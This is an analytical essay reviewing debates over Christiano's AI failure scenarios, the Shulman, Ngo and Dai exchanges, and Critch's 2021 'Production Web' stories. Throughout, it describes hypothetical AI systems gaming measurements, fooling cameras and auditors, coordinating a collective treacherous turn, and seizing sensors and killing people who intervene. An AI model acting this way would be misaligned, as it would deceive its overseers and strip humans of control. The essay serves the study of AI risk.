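Christiano explained to Shulman that the only problem in Part I is specifying goals, and that he did not expect robot armies in the short term in that scenario. He thought people could probably build systems that really do avoid killing anyone. For instance, a developer could train a system to take actions it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. People would give a video of a massacre a terrible rating, so the system would avoid massacres. But the world could still go badly wrong in ways that depend on facts too complicated for people to follow, even if the videos looked fine.

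He considered this important because much discussion of AI safety was about finding an objective that stops an AI from killing everyone. He thought this was the uninteresting part of specifying an objective, and that concentrating on it made people optimistic about solutions he considered obviously inadequate. If an AI did kill everyone, he expected the cause to be inner misalignment.

Shulman quoted earlier work in which Christiano had imagined an AI whose actions people choose by rating the observations it predicts. Such an AI has a reason to control its cameras, because making a camera show something good is much easier than making the world good. It could help an outside attacker corrupt the camera, or set up a copy of itself on another server to organise the tampering. People would struggle to detect either plan even if the AI were only as clever as a human. Once an AI controls the cameras,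 an acceptable video no longer shows that people are alive. Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no company would build a system with this weakness, or only meant that the tampering would come before the armies.

Christiano replied that the earlier work had described a problem, and that he expected people to solve it. His median outcome was that they would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The failures he found most realistic were therefore near misses, in which people had solved enough of the problem to prevent blatant disasters and had AI to help defend them against other AI. Most ways of corrupting a camera also pass through intermediate stages that contain hints of tampering, which a weaker AI could recognise and give a low score. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late. Someone who expected things to go badly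 overall would picture failures in which people had never come close to succeeding. Readers who found the essay frightening might not have guessed that Part I is peaceful in large part because Christiano was optimistic about alignment.

"Late" here means that a lot happens before the breakdown, though very little calendar time might pass. Christiano expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity, when machines drive technological progress faster than people can follow. AI systems could then do a great deal of thinking and acting within a few months. He agreed with Shulman that a robot takeover would follow "shortly later in objective time", perhaps after roughly a year. The interval would depend mostly on how early alignment began to fail.

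For this reason he called Part I misleading. The period it describes might seem very short to an onlooker, and if machines had built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's entire energy output) by 2050, he doubted that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He considered the sentence about spreading through the stars the most misleading, and it is also the line that best supports the peaceful reading.

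He still defended writing about that period because it contained the last moments when people could have prevented doom, and it is far too late once robot armies are killing everyone. He thought a sensible person who heard that robots would kill everyone would be incredulous and would blame the earlier point where everything got out of control. Starting from the killing also leads people to underestimate how hard alignment is. He had also wanted a description that would be reasonably accurate even if his views about the singularity were wrong.

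These are good reasons for beginning the story where he did, but they don't explain why he left out what came next. Another sentence or two in Part I might have prevented most of the confusion. Two years later, in a comment on *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, he called the omission an error. He had skipped the failure after the singularity because the damage was irreversible by then and no important decisions remained. But he was assuming a massive acceleration in growth, and accepted that the story would sound very different to someone who didn't share that assumption. Such a reader has no reason to think the peaceful period is short.

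Shulman ended the 2019 exchange by doubting that the world of Part I would last even that long. He thought people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse most of the damage. If they had already lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly everything else. The intermediate case he could imagine was one in which AI systems took over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control.

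### Whether Part I needs agents

In 2020 Ben Pace, who works on LessWrong, cut the essay to half its length and the comments to less than a tenth of theirs. He renamed Part I "failure by loss of control", in which the systems are only trying to do their jobs very well, and Part II "failure by enemy action", in which they deliberately act against people to take power.

Pace's version of Part I was starker than the original. In it, the figures for economic output, crime, life satisfaction and approval of Congress all improve, but crime continues, nobody builds anything new, and people lead miserable lives without being able to find this out. Christiano, by contrast, had written that people really would get richer for a while. Pace warned that he had probably made the most errors where he tried to be more concrete than the essay.

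Commenters disliked the label "enemy action". One said it would make sense if the worry were human enemies deploying AI, but Christiano was worried about people accidentally training misaligned AI. Such an AI would not hate people, the commenter said, and they would merely be in its way. The commenter preferred Christiano's own term, "influence-seeking". Pace explained that he had chosen the label because Christiano's examples were all agents that could harm the people around them. He added that accident and adversarial action were much the same here, since the accident was creating agents that then stole everyone's resources.

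The labels also suggested that only Part II involved agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach a goal. This was wrong, according to a later correction under the summary, which referred readers to the 2021 exchange between Ngo and Christiano.

In his post, Ngo had discussed Part I among the risks that don't require thinking of AI systems as autonomous agents with general abilities. On this interpretation, Part I is about narrow AI, meaning systems that each handle one kind of task. The text gives this some support, because Part II is where Christiano first mentions systems that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to specific goals.

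Ngo didn't believe that narrow systems could do what Part I requires of them. He asked how anyone would train a system on whether a type of extortion will lead to an arrest a few months later, or how a police system would stop surveys from exposing its failures. A system that pushes a measurement to an extreme while inventive people try to prevent it has to deal with many things that nobody measures, and Ngo thought this would take reasoning about as powerful and general as a human's.

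He argued that developers should find it easier to train a very general system to pursue vague but worthwhile goals, much as people can follow vague instructions, so Christiano needed to explain why the system would stick to crude measurements. Christiano could answer that it would learn the wrong goals at first and then deceive people or resist correction. But that is the standard concern about misaligned agents, so Part I would not describe a separate risk.

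Christiano largely accepted that conclusion. He replied that he had said nothing about narrowness or agency and hadn't meant to distinguish the essay's two parts that way. When Ngo asked whether Part I, like Part II, was mainly about systems with a detailed understanding of the world, Christiano said yes. He wasn't sure that his argument differed from what Ngo called the second species argument, the worry that AI agents whose goals conflict with humanity's may end up with power.

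Ngo and Christiano tested the distinction on Facebook's news feed. Ngo offered it as an example of something that steers the future in a weak sense, towards political polarisation, without being an agent. Christiano thought it steered the world only in the way a toaster steers it towards more toast. The feed pursues something short-term that happens to cause polarisation, and improving the feed would not make it better at polarising people. If it chose its actions for their long-term effect on polarisation, he would say it was steering, and he assumed Ngo would then call it an agent. Human thinking is more or less the only thing that steers the future in this stronger sense at present, and Part I is about what happens once machines do it too.

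Ngo added a note to the post saying he no longer fully endorsed the section, and removed the section from another copy. He told Christiano that he was now much more sympathetic to the argument. The exchange settles what Christiano meant, though Ngo's mistake was understandable, since Christiano mentions "optimizers pursuing simple goals" in Part I without saying how well they understand the world. It also makes Part I less reassuring. If the systems in it can plan around human opposition, they could presumably use force as well, and they remain peaceful only while they have nothing to gain from force.

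### When nobody puts up a fight

In the same 2021 discussion, another participant asked Christiano why people in Part I couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones. He answered that they might keep trying to solve the problem and failing, especially if serious investment began only five or ten years before a singularity. When they finally tried to replace the systems already in use, they might fail at that too. He thought the whimper might therefore turn into something abrupt, unless people were too disorganised to put up a fight.

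Christiano considered such disorganisation fairly likely if a catastrophe happened at all, and said it might be the most likely way to fail. He also described a version in which everything still looks fine to humans because they have permanently lost the ability to perceive or affect the real world, especially away from Earth. He took this version seriously, and it comes closest to what Matthews described. But it is peaceful only because AI systems have already won so completely that nobody resists them, and Christiano later said that misaligned power-seeking was the main way Part I would become locked in.

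Part I supports a catastrophe without a visible attack, and Christiano's clarifications allow for one that people never notice. Neither supports the idea that machines never take power. Even in the original wording, AI systems eventually oppose any large attempt at reform, and people lose their hold on what Christiano calls the levers of power. "Irrelevance" fairly describes how this might look to the people living through it, but a newcomer who knew only that word would probably assume that people could take back control if they wanted to.

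## The reading in which many systems turn against people

Part II of the essay leaves little doubt that machines take power. Influence-seeking systems behave well for years, then stop cooperating once people could no longer recover if those systems failed. Several readers of *What failure looks like* recognised this as Bostrom's treacherous turn, carried out by many systems instead of one. On their reading, Christiano kept the betrayal but changed what carries it out and what the world looks like when it happens.

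Many AIs, built by different companies for different jobs, would have to turn against people at about the same time, whereas Bostrom's single AI only has to decide for itself when to turn. If they turned at different times, people and the systems that were still loyal could deal with them one by one. Much of the argument about Part II has been about whether they would turn together.

### Bostrom's story with a larger cast

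In the comments under the essay, one reader contrasted real machine-learning systems with the "hyper-rational" machines of earlier stories, such as an AI that works out from first principles that it must make endless paperclips. Real systems, the reader argued, fail at random or slowly game some measure. Another commenter thought this was unfair to the older stories, and matched Bostrom's sequence to Christiano's stage by stage:

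| Stage | Bostrom's single AI | Christiano's many systems |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Hides its aims while it is weak | Gain influence by gaming tests |
| Turn | Strikes once it is strong enough | Care more about holding influence after a collapse than about existing institutions |
| Takeover | Reshapes the world | Ignore leaders' orders, and the response to this fails too |

Others made the same comparison more briefly. In *Text Reviews*, the blogger niplav (2020) called the scenario a "collective treacherous turn". Pace's summary of the discussion described it as "the classic Bostromian scenario", and added that AI would become more capable gradually but the turn would be fairly sudden and without clear signals.

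Pace's version is slightly oversimplified. Christiano does expect warning signs, since individual systems occasionally fail spectacularly before the end, but people can't tell from these failures how much danger they are in. He also allows for a takeover with no visible catastrophe.

Still, the comparison is mostly right. Part II keeps the deception, and with it Bostrom's point that good behaviour in testing is poor evidence of good goals. It usually keeps the abrupt ending, after which people get no second chance. It drops the sealed laboratory and the single machine, and sets the turn in a world that AI has already transformed. The LessWrong reviewer who called Part II a piecemeal treacherous turn valued this last change because Yudkowsky's students had long thought about one AI improving itself in a world much like our own, but less about a world that AI was already running.

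The change also means that no single system has to be strong enough to take over alone. Bostrom's AI needs enough of a lead to defeat everybody else, including rival AI projects. In Part II, the systems that turn against people only have to be stronger together than humans and whatever AI remains on the human side. People will already have given them much of that strength by putting them in charge of companies, police forces and armies.

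### Why powerful systems might police each other

Ngo raised the main objection in the comments under *What failure looks like*. He expected the most influential of the influence-seeking systems to police each other and strengthen whatever prevents catastrophes, because they have the most to lose from one. He compared them to world leaders. Humanity may already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. The leaders would need strong ways to coordinate and to bind themselves to a deal that would still hold after the coups.

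Wei Dai replied that a catastrophe might become a faster or surer way for AI systems to gain influence than working within the rules. The systems might predict that humans would otherwise organise to take back what they had lost. They might expect to seize a lot of human property in the confusion, or expect frightened people to hand them more power to deal with the crisis.

Dai also doubted that the systems would need to coordinate much. In China's warlord era, many military commanders became independent rulers at around the same time without a binding agreement. Dai thought that world leaders today, especially in rich democracies, refrain from launching coups because they can't see anything they could do afterwards that would be better than using the power they already have.

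The warlord example supports part of Dai's case by showing that armed subordinates can all stop obeying at once without planning to, because each can see that the centre has lost control. But the commanders were responding to a central government that had already weakened, so the example is less helpful in explaining how AI systems would bring down a working one. Christiano's answer is an outside shock, such as a war or a cyberattack.

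Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a system that stays loyal keeps 10 units of influence whatever the others do. If it joins a takeover that succeeds, it gets 15. If it joins one that fails, people shut it down and it gets nothing. Joining gives it more influence on average only if the chance of success is above two-thirds.

Ngo's most influential systems have more to lose. One with 14 units would need a chance of success above 93% to gain by joining. But Dai's systems can't count on keeping what they have. If a system with 10 units expects people to take back half of them, it gains by joining once the chance of success is above one-third. The calculation assumes that the system cares only about its average result, so a more cautious system would want better odds.

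In reply, Ngo narrowed his objection to the question of whether a set of systems that could cause a catastrophe, and would gain from it, could coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. There are far fewer countries than companies, and each can do far more damage, so a small group would be enough.

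Dai asked whether the world wouldn't reach that point sooner or later if nobody solved alignment. He also suggested that the systems might never cause a catastrophe, because if they expected to control most of the universe eventually, they would have no reason to "rock the boat" by taking what little humans had left. He considered this almost as bad, because people would still have lost nearly all of the future.

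Ngo answered that he was mostly questioning whether things would go badly in this particular way. He thought the world would probably cross the threshold but was very uncertain, since this depended on unknowns such as whether attack or defence would have the advantage, what share of the powerful systems would be mostly aligned, how willing the systems would be to take risks, and how they would govern themselves. So neither of them thought that policing made unaligned AI safe, but they disagreed about whether it would prevent a sudden collapse.

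### Christiano's two equilibria

Christiano gave a fuller answer in a workshop talk in February 2023, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023). He described what he saw as the most likely route to catastrophe, and spent the last part of the talk on why many systems might fail together.

He began with a world in which AI is everywhere before anything bad happens. AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most computer code, handle complicated lawsuits, make most financial trades and would fight any war. He noted how quickly an industry that doubles in size every year would grow from billions of dollars to trillions, which would take about ten years.

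People in this world understand very little of what goes on around them. Christiano said he already saw a data centre much as he saw a living thing, which recovers from an injury without his knowing how. At present, though, somebody does understand how data centres work. Once nobody does, people can no longer judge an AI's decisions by examining them, so they have to train it on their outcomes. They also have to rely on other AI systems to catch its mistakes, because human monitors are too slow and know too little.

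He didn't see any of this as a sign of failure. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems eventually could take over if all of them tried, but people wait to reach that point until they have good reason to believe the systems won't try. In 2023, by contrast, he thought humanity would probably be fine if every system trained by deep learning turned against it at once.

The systems might turn against people for either of the two reasons in the essay, to secure a high score permanently or to pursue an unrelated goal they had hidden during training. Christiano found both reasons plausible and thought having two made the danger greater.

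Christiano had described a range of ways an AI that wanted a high score might cheat, from flattering the people who give the score, to falsifying records, to disempowering humanity. An audience member asked why such an AI would keep trying more and more dangerous things. Christiano replied that he didn't expect it to escalate steadily. If people would eventually detect and punish the smaller forms of cheating, then those are mistakes from the AI's point of view, and it would stop making them. Like the AI in his warehouse example, it might become honest, or it might cheat only when it expected to get away with it. The warnings people get therefore might not grow gradually more serious.

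Another participant wondered how much of the problem would remain if the AI treated each human judgement as evidence about what people want rather than as a number to maximise. Christiano was interested in such methods but thought the difficulty would move to the AI's initial beliefs and how it interpreted the evidence. After years of looking at the options, he saw none that seemed great but many that might work.

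He then wrote that a single misbehaving AI isn't generally a problem in this world, because other systems will oppose it or report it to people. As long as that is true, every system behaves well, even those that would like to take over, because any that tried alone would be caught. Once a joint takeover would succeed, all of them have the chance to join one at the same time.

Christiano compared the result to a revolt or a coup. The situation has two equilibria, meaning states that continue because nobody gains by being the only one to act differently. In one, people are in control, and each AI obeys because it expects the others to crush it if it doesn't. In the other, people have no control, and each AI expects the others to join the rebellion, so it isn't afraid of them. The AIs can have the same goals in both. With the invented numbers above, each AI's chance of success depends on how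 many others it expects to join, so a change in expectations alone can make rebellion worthwhile.

This largely answers Ngo's objection. The systems can sincerely police each other out of self-interest and still stop later. But it also means his objection describes a real equilibrium, which might last a long time if people and loyal systems keep the chance of a successful takeover low.

Several things could tip the world from one state into the other. A war, for example, makes it harder for people to notice and fix problems. Some systems might then decide that a takeover will probably work, and act. As the world becomes stranger and human control looks weaker, more systems conclude that they should join while they can. They might also signal to each other that it is time to act, as human rebels do.

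How far this goes depends on how easily the systems could win. Human control may be quite stable if a takeover would need nearly all of them, because a few systems turning against people won't persuade the rest. But if a small number could overpower humanity, a few may be enough to end it. Human control would then become more fragile as AI became more powerful, even if the systems' goals didn't change.

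The most useful exchange in the discussion was about North Korea. An audience member asked whether the takeover had to happen everywhere, or whether the AI systems in one badly run country might seize their chance first. Christiano said it depended on what the systems wanted. An AI that wanted to control its own computer for even thirty seconds would cause small, local failures, which could be excellent evidence. The danger would come if developers trained later systems on each failure as an example of what not to do, because those systems might learn that bad behaviour had to be bigger to succeed. Even the loss of a country could teach them this if it went into the training data.

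He would have been surprised to see anything as obvious as that. He expected strange incidents, such as an AI wrecking a server, that take some imagination to connect with a global catastrophe. He called his conclusions somewhat speculative and put the chance of such outcomes at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. He also expected that if the problems were real, clear experimental evidence would probably appear in advance, but he was less hopeful about how people would respond to it. He told the workshop that if a language model threatened to murder a user's family, people would not give up on language models, though he would have loved them to.

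### Systems that fail alike

niplav was more sceptical of Part II than of Part I, mainly because a collective turn seemed to demand a lot of coordination between systems of very different intelligence. Each would have a reason to move early, so as to gain an advantage over the others, but early moves would alert people. A less intelligent system might also simply misjudge the moment. niplav wanted to know how often such premature turns would happen as systems became smarter, and whether the rate would change smoothly or jump. If clumsy attempts come first and come often, people get many warnings.

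Even so, niplav thought Part II held up fairly well, partly because AI systems might cooperate in ways that people can't. Two systems could merge their goals into one and both pursue it, which would bind them much more tightly than a treaty binds two governments. Nobody has shown that systems built by machine learning could do this reliably, or that either could check whether the other had done it.

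A simpler possibility requires no bargain between the systems. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, took it up in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020), which considers how similar advanced AI systems will be to each other. Training a large model is very expensive and copying it is cheap, so many of the systems in use may be copies or close relatives of a few models. If one copy has a flaw that makes it turn on people in certain conditions, the others have it too, so they can fail together without conspiring.

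Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster then at OpenAI, imagined that perhaps three to ten companies would be able to train the largest models. Developers would adapt each model for different jobs, but if they did so mostly through instructions, its deepest values would still come from the original training. All the copies of one company's model could then act as a single faction. The "many systems" of Part II might then be fewer than a dozen factions, which is much closer to Ngo's easy case of countries than to his hard case of companies.

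Using AI systems to monitor each other also gives less protection when the systems are similar, because several safeguards are better than one only if they fail in different circumstances. If the system that guards a data centre and the system that runs it are versions of the same model, an event that turns one against people may also turn the other.

Shared values don't guarantee cooperation, though. Copies of a system are natural allies if they all want the same thing to happen in the world, but if each wants a high score for itself, their interests compete, like those of equally greedy people. They might still rebel together, since each could gain from the loss of human control, but they would then have to share what they had won. They would still need to meet Ngo's requirement of a deal that survives the coup.

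Similarity between AI systems can also help people, because discovering what is wrong with one copy tells them which others to recall. Kokotajlo has discussed a scheme that would use this, in which a government or company offers a reward to any misaligned AI that admits it is misaligned. Most early systems can expect only to work under close supervision, so the reward might appeal to them more than waiting for a revolt that may never come. Researchers could then ask the AI what it wanted and work out where its training had gone wrong. An AI would keep quiet if it expected people to break their promise, and his main worry was that they would, since AI systems have no legal rights and voters might not like spending money to keep one running.

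### What exactly would happen in the collapse?

One reader returned to the essay for its examples of influence-seeking agents and found that "it's all very vague". The passage about failing automated systems causing others to fail didn't specify what the systems would be doing or explain why people could recover from some shocks and not others. The reader asked whether AI would have to control the armed forces for the failure to be permanent, or only basic infrastructure, and how well the systems would need to cooperate to stop people from defeating them one at a time. After rereading the essay, the reader thought the scenario was less likely than before.

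The complaint is fair. A story that fits almost any sequence of failures can't easily be wrong, and it gives people little to look for. Still, Christiano's warning against precise visions of catastrophe is a good reason not to insist on details.

The passage also treats two kinds of failure as one. Some systems break down because the shock has put them in situations unlike their training, while others remain capable but stop cooperating because cooperation no longer serves their goals. These might look the same from the outside for a while, but they call for different precautions. Backups and better testing would help with systems that break down, but a system that has decided to defect will behave well in the tests, and the backup may defect with it.

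In the talk, Christiano clearly leaned towards defection, which makes the story less vague. In his cascade, systems watch events, judge that human control is failing and choose to join in. This suggests that people can recover for as long as enough capable systems still expect the rebels to lose. He didn't estimate how many systems would be enough, or say which institutions the rebels would need to hold. He also said that he could cut almost any single element from the story and some risk would remain, so doubts about the cascade do little to weaken his wider worry.

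Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked out that wider worry in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He meant his analysis to cover one system or many, a fast or slow takeoff, and faults in either the training objective or the goal that the system actually learned. The systems only had to end up seeking power on a scale that led to catastrophe. He was partly answering people who believed that humanity would be safe as long as no single machine suddenly became superintelligent, so he paid close attention to deployment decisions, warning shots and how society might correct its mistakes. Because his version doesn't depend on the details of the cascade, it gives a newcomer less to picture.

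## The failure stories of 2021 and the dispute over alignment or competition

Two stories published in 2021 gave newcomers much more to picture. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked as an algorithmic stock trader and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* on 31 March. A week later Christiano posted *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months earlier and remembered to publish because of Critch's post. In both, companies hand the economy over to machines, people grow richer for a while, and humans end up dead or powerless. Critch and Christiano agreed on much of the plot, but Critch mainly blamed competition, while Christiano blamed the machines' goals.

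### Production Web

Critch's main story, "Production Web", begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into management software that studies a firm's cash flows, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let the software direct their staff and even settle conflicts. As it spreads through nearly every industry, companies that hold back fall behind. It replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

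The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site and electricity. This network, called the production web, eventually needs nothing from outside companies. One member develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

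Each company tries, roughly, to maximise production in its industry. Its actual goals are encoded in a huge set of numbers that developers tuned for good business results early in the boom and that nobody can interpret. People enjoy a flood of cheap goods. The companies switch to purely digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail that would have shown what the companies were doing. Even the board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. Critics struggle to bring a legal case because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare, and consumers are doing very well.

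By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the companies have well-defended facilities that people depend on for their basic needs, so nobody can stop them. They no longer have to keep people happy, and less and less of their activity benefits humans. They use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the atmosphere, until humans can no longer survive.

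Most of this resembles Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay, including the prosperity and the slow loss of understanding. But Critch continued the story to extinction, so readers could not mistake his ending for humans only becoming irrelevant. His story also needs no treacherous turn, because the companies can keep producing after they stop needing customers, without planning a revolt.

### A walk to a restaurant

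Critch then retold the story twice with the steps in a different order, and humanity dies out in all three versions. In the second, engineers automate their own jobs first, and managers lose theirs later. In the third, some banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose importance. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments could do so only through a civil war against the companies and everybody who depends on them.

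He varied the order to illustrate what he called a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out which step. His example was a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the path for the rest, and people can swap places without changing where they all eat. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going.

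In Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. The order in which software replaces managers and engineers doesn't matter, as long as companies that automate keep overtaking those that don't. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might therefore not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete. Critch wanted to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level, which he said people still had to work out, and to find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

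He accepted that one could also explain the extinction as the combined behaviour of many agents. He compared the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body in different ways. He wanted researchers to take more seriously the explanation in which competition gradually causes humans to lose control of the world and then die out, an idea close to what others later called gradual disempowerment. He didn't think all such processes were harmful, and supported a proposal to have regulators compete to offer better solutions to the risks of AI.

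Critch's three versions are a sensible answer to Christiano's warning that any precise vision of catastrophe is unlikely, since the argument doesn't depend on one sequence of events. But Critch chose how each version ends, so they illustrate robustness without demonstrating it. One reviewer on the forum pointed out that Critch assumed the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a product. The same reviewer still made everyone they mentored in alignment study the post, because it showed that catastrophe doesn't require a single agent to take over the world. An AI alignment reading group at Oregon State University also read it.

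"Flash Economy", the fast version, takes a little over a year. A fictional company called CoinMart invents a digital currency and gives away bargaining software to encourage people to use the currency. Developers use the software to create organisations that run themselves, arrange deals between human companies by email and take a share of the profits. Five of these organisations exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Some run anonymous news sites that leak true information about companies, which makes the companies more willing to deal with the organisations. By day 150 the organisations have arrangements with almost every major company. They build free houses, at first 10,000 a day, and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

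In the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its materials run out. If none ran out, one factory would become more than 60 million in ten days. The three organisations divide the planet between them to avoid fighting, and humans die for lack of resources, as before.

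Critch thought computer scientists might find this version easier to analyse, because machines make most of the decisions and researchers can specify those decisions in technical terms. It also separates a very fast takeoff from control by a single system, two ideas that Bostrom's readers tended to connect.

### More auditors, more cameras

Christiano's story also starts with a boom. Machine learning runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and automated finance systems pay for more of everything. Nobody knows whether it is a bubble, but investors can see huge solar farms going up and want a share. The American defence establishment has no idea what a war would now look like, and its top priority is to keep the boom moving as quickly in the United States as in China.

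At first people can follow what is happening, but soon they can't say why one robot design is better than another or assess a forecast of the economy six months out, so they judge the machines by results. They know that Amazon pays its shareholders, that American cities come through elaborate war games safely, and that the numbers in their investment accounts go up.

Some of these results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city because communications from the city still make everything look fine.

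People repair each of these failures. They penalize a system heavily in training if a fraud comes to light later, train on corrected audit figures, check on cities by satellite, and audit the auditors. If someone threatens an auditor, the office cameras will show it, and if someone corrupts one camera, a hundred others remain. The repairs work in the sense that the systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious even a year later.

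Meanwhile, the world becomes harder to understand. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives can talk about their companies only because AI gives them talking points. People could still shut everything down while experts worked out what was going on. But the harm isn't clear, people are getting beautiful new homes, and any country that shut down alone would become militarily irrelevant.

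Drones then become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced to their owners. Governments respond by using surveillance and bookkeeping to hold somebody responsible for every attack. People can tell the rules work, because nobody is dying, but they don't know how.

People also train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, and for a time the warnings lead to real changes. But a watchdog trained to find frightening stories can always produce one, and in the end nobody can tell the real warnings from the bogus ones. Some AI auditors investigate and find no problem, while more sceptical ones always report a problem that they can't explain to humans.

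Finally, the machines seize the sensors. They insert security flaws, disrupt communications, take over data centres and permanently replace the training data with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and none of this appears in any report. When asked how bad this outcome was meant to be, Christiano said that AI systems would most likely either kill people incidentally while seizing the sensors or spend a negligible share of their resources on keeping people alive and happy but powerless.

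This is Part I with the ending he left out in 2019. It also shows the weakness of Part I's repairs more clearly than the essay did, because here people make many repairs and make them well. But they can improve a sensor only by thinking of a new way to check on the machines, and human thinking stays slow while everything else speeds up.

### How seriously he took it

Christiano's story differs from his best guess in three ways: alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. These percentiles describe how far the story is from his expectations, not how likely it is to happen.

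He had also made inner misalignment a surprisingly small problem. Every system in the story pursues a natural extension of the objective that developers trained it on, and he considered this one of the least realistic parts. He listed several other ways the story could go:

- An AI might care only about the score that goes to its own copy. It would then need to seize only the hardware it runs on, rather than all the world's sensors.
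- An AI might have some unrelated goal and behave well until it could win, as in Part II. It wouldn't have to fool any cameras, as long as people couldn't take back control. Both this change and the previous one usually bring failure earlier.
- Society might be less competent. AI systems would commit fraud and theft everywhere, people would yell at each other, and the means of correcting the situation would collapse much sooner.
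- The change from a slightly weird world to the singularity might take anywhere from 3 to 30 years. The story assumes about three, which he thought a bit fast, and a slower change would give people more time to solve the problem.
- AI might help researchers solve alignment during the boom, and much depends on how well they use it.

Commenters asked about several things the story leaves out, and one wondered why it had no real wars, since rapid technological change could tempt a country to use a temporary advantage. Christiano said that he had mostly followed the trend of recent decades, and that a war might come before the boom really took off. This answer is rather weak. War is one of the shocks that could start the collapse in Part II, so leaving it out makes the systems for catching fraud look more reliable than they might be.

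Another commenter asked why no security AI would expose the others and collect a large reward. Christiano agreed that people would train systems to explain risks to them, so the plan to capture the sensors has to look harmless even after someone points out every catch. The plan might depend on computer systems interacting in ways humans can't follow, or on machines whose effects nobody could test at reasonable cost. He acknowledged that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual expectations. This is probably the story's most doubtful step, since one warning that people could understand and check might stop the plan.

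Wei Dai asked why the researchers in the story didn't use AI to improve alignment, for instance by having AI advisers criticise each other's proposals. Christiano replied that they do, and that the story's AI systems were already built with such methods or better ones. Dai wanted him to explain what happened when the researchers tried. The story doesn't include that explanation, though a reader who is hopeful about alignment would want it.

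A more basic complaint was that the AI in such stories is always too dumb to tell a measurement from the thing it measures. Christiano answered that his machines understand the difference perfectly well. He compared them to humans, who know that evolution selected for having many descendants and that play, love and friendship are mediocre approximations to that, but still prefer them.

Someone else asked whether AI negotiators could arrange an international halt while people still understood enough to want one. Christiano thought this was feasible and possibly the easiest way to avoid the disaster.

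### Would an aligned company do this?

The dispute took place in the comments under Critch's post. Christiano asked why any company would try to maximise production if its AI systems served its shareholders. He argued that a company that served them would still automate, join the network and produce as efficiently as it could, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who need food and oxygen. If these ran short, its AI would try as hard to secure food and oxygen as other AI tries to build factories. An aligned chief executive would also warn the board while there was still time to reach an agreement with the other companies. Vanessa Kosoy also thought Critch's systems were misaligned in the usual sense. She could see why a world with many AI systems might need extra research, for instance because AIs that each served their own user could still leave everyone worse off. But she didn't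 find that problem highlighted in his stories.

One commenter questioned whether companies even now aim to benefit their shareholders. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor in which they also own shares. The shareholders then gain on one holding but lose overall. An AI could therefore faithfully raise a company's share price without benefiting its shareholders.

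Critch's own answer was that alignment comes in degrees. He pointed out that 0.9999 is very close to 1, but multiplying it by itself a million times leaves practically nothing. He then described how a company might drift from its board's wishes. At first the company's automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell the chief executive to act without them, even if it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree to stop together.

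Christiano thought this supported his side. He wrote that keeping people satisfied from one decision to the next while moving further from what they want is "a paradigm example of being misaligned", and so is taking people's property and not giving it back when they ask. Critch later offered a description that fits both views fairly well, in which the web as a whole is misaligned with human culture, but each part is aligned enough with the people who deal with it that they let it continue.

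Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano might really disagree about how hard the meetings would be. If a small team could check the chief executive in a couple of days, the system starts out only slightly misaligned, and competition makes the directors skip the check. If checking the system takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, the directors never had a well-aligned system. Critch and Christiano didn't settle the disagreement, but this seems the most useful way to put it, because researchers could estimate how long such a check takes.

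### What it costs to care about people

Critch also believed that systems that aimed only to acquire more resources would outcompete those that cared about things like people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He imagined a world that saves 99% of its income and one person who saves only 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which further supports his view that the change would be slow. He noted that taxes already transfer much more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

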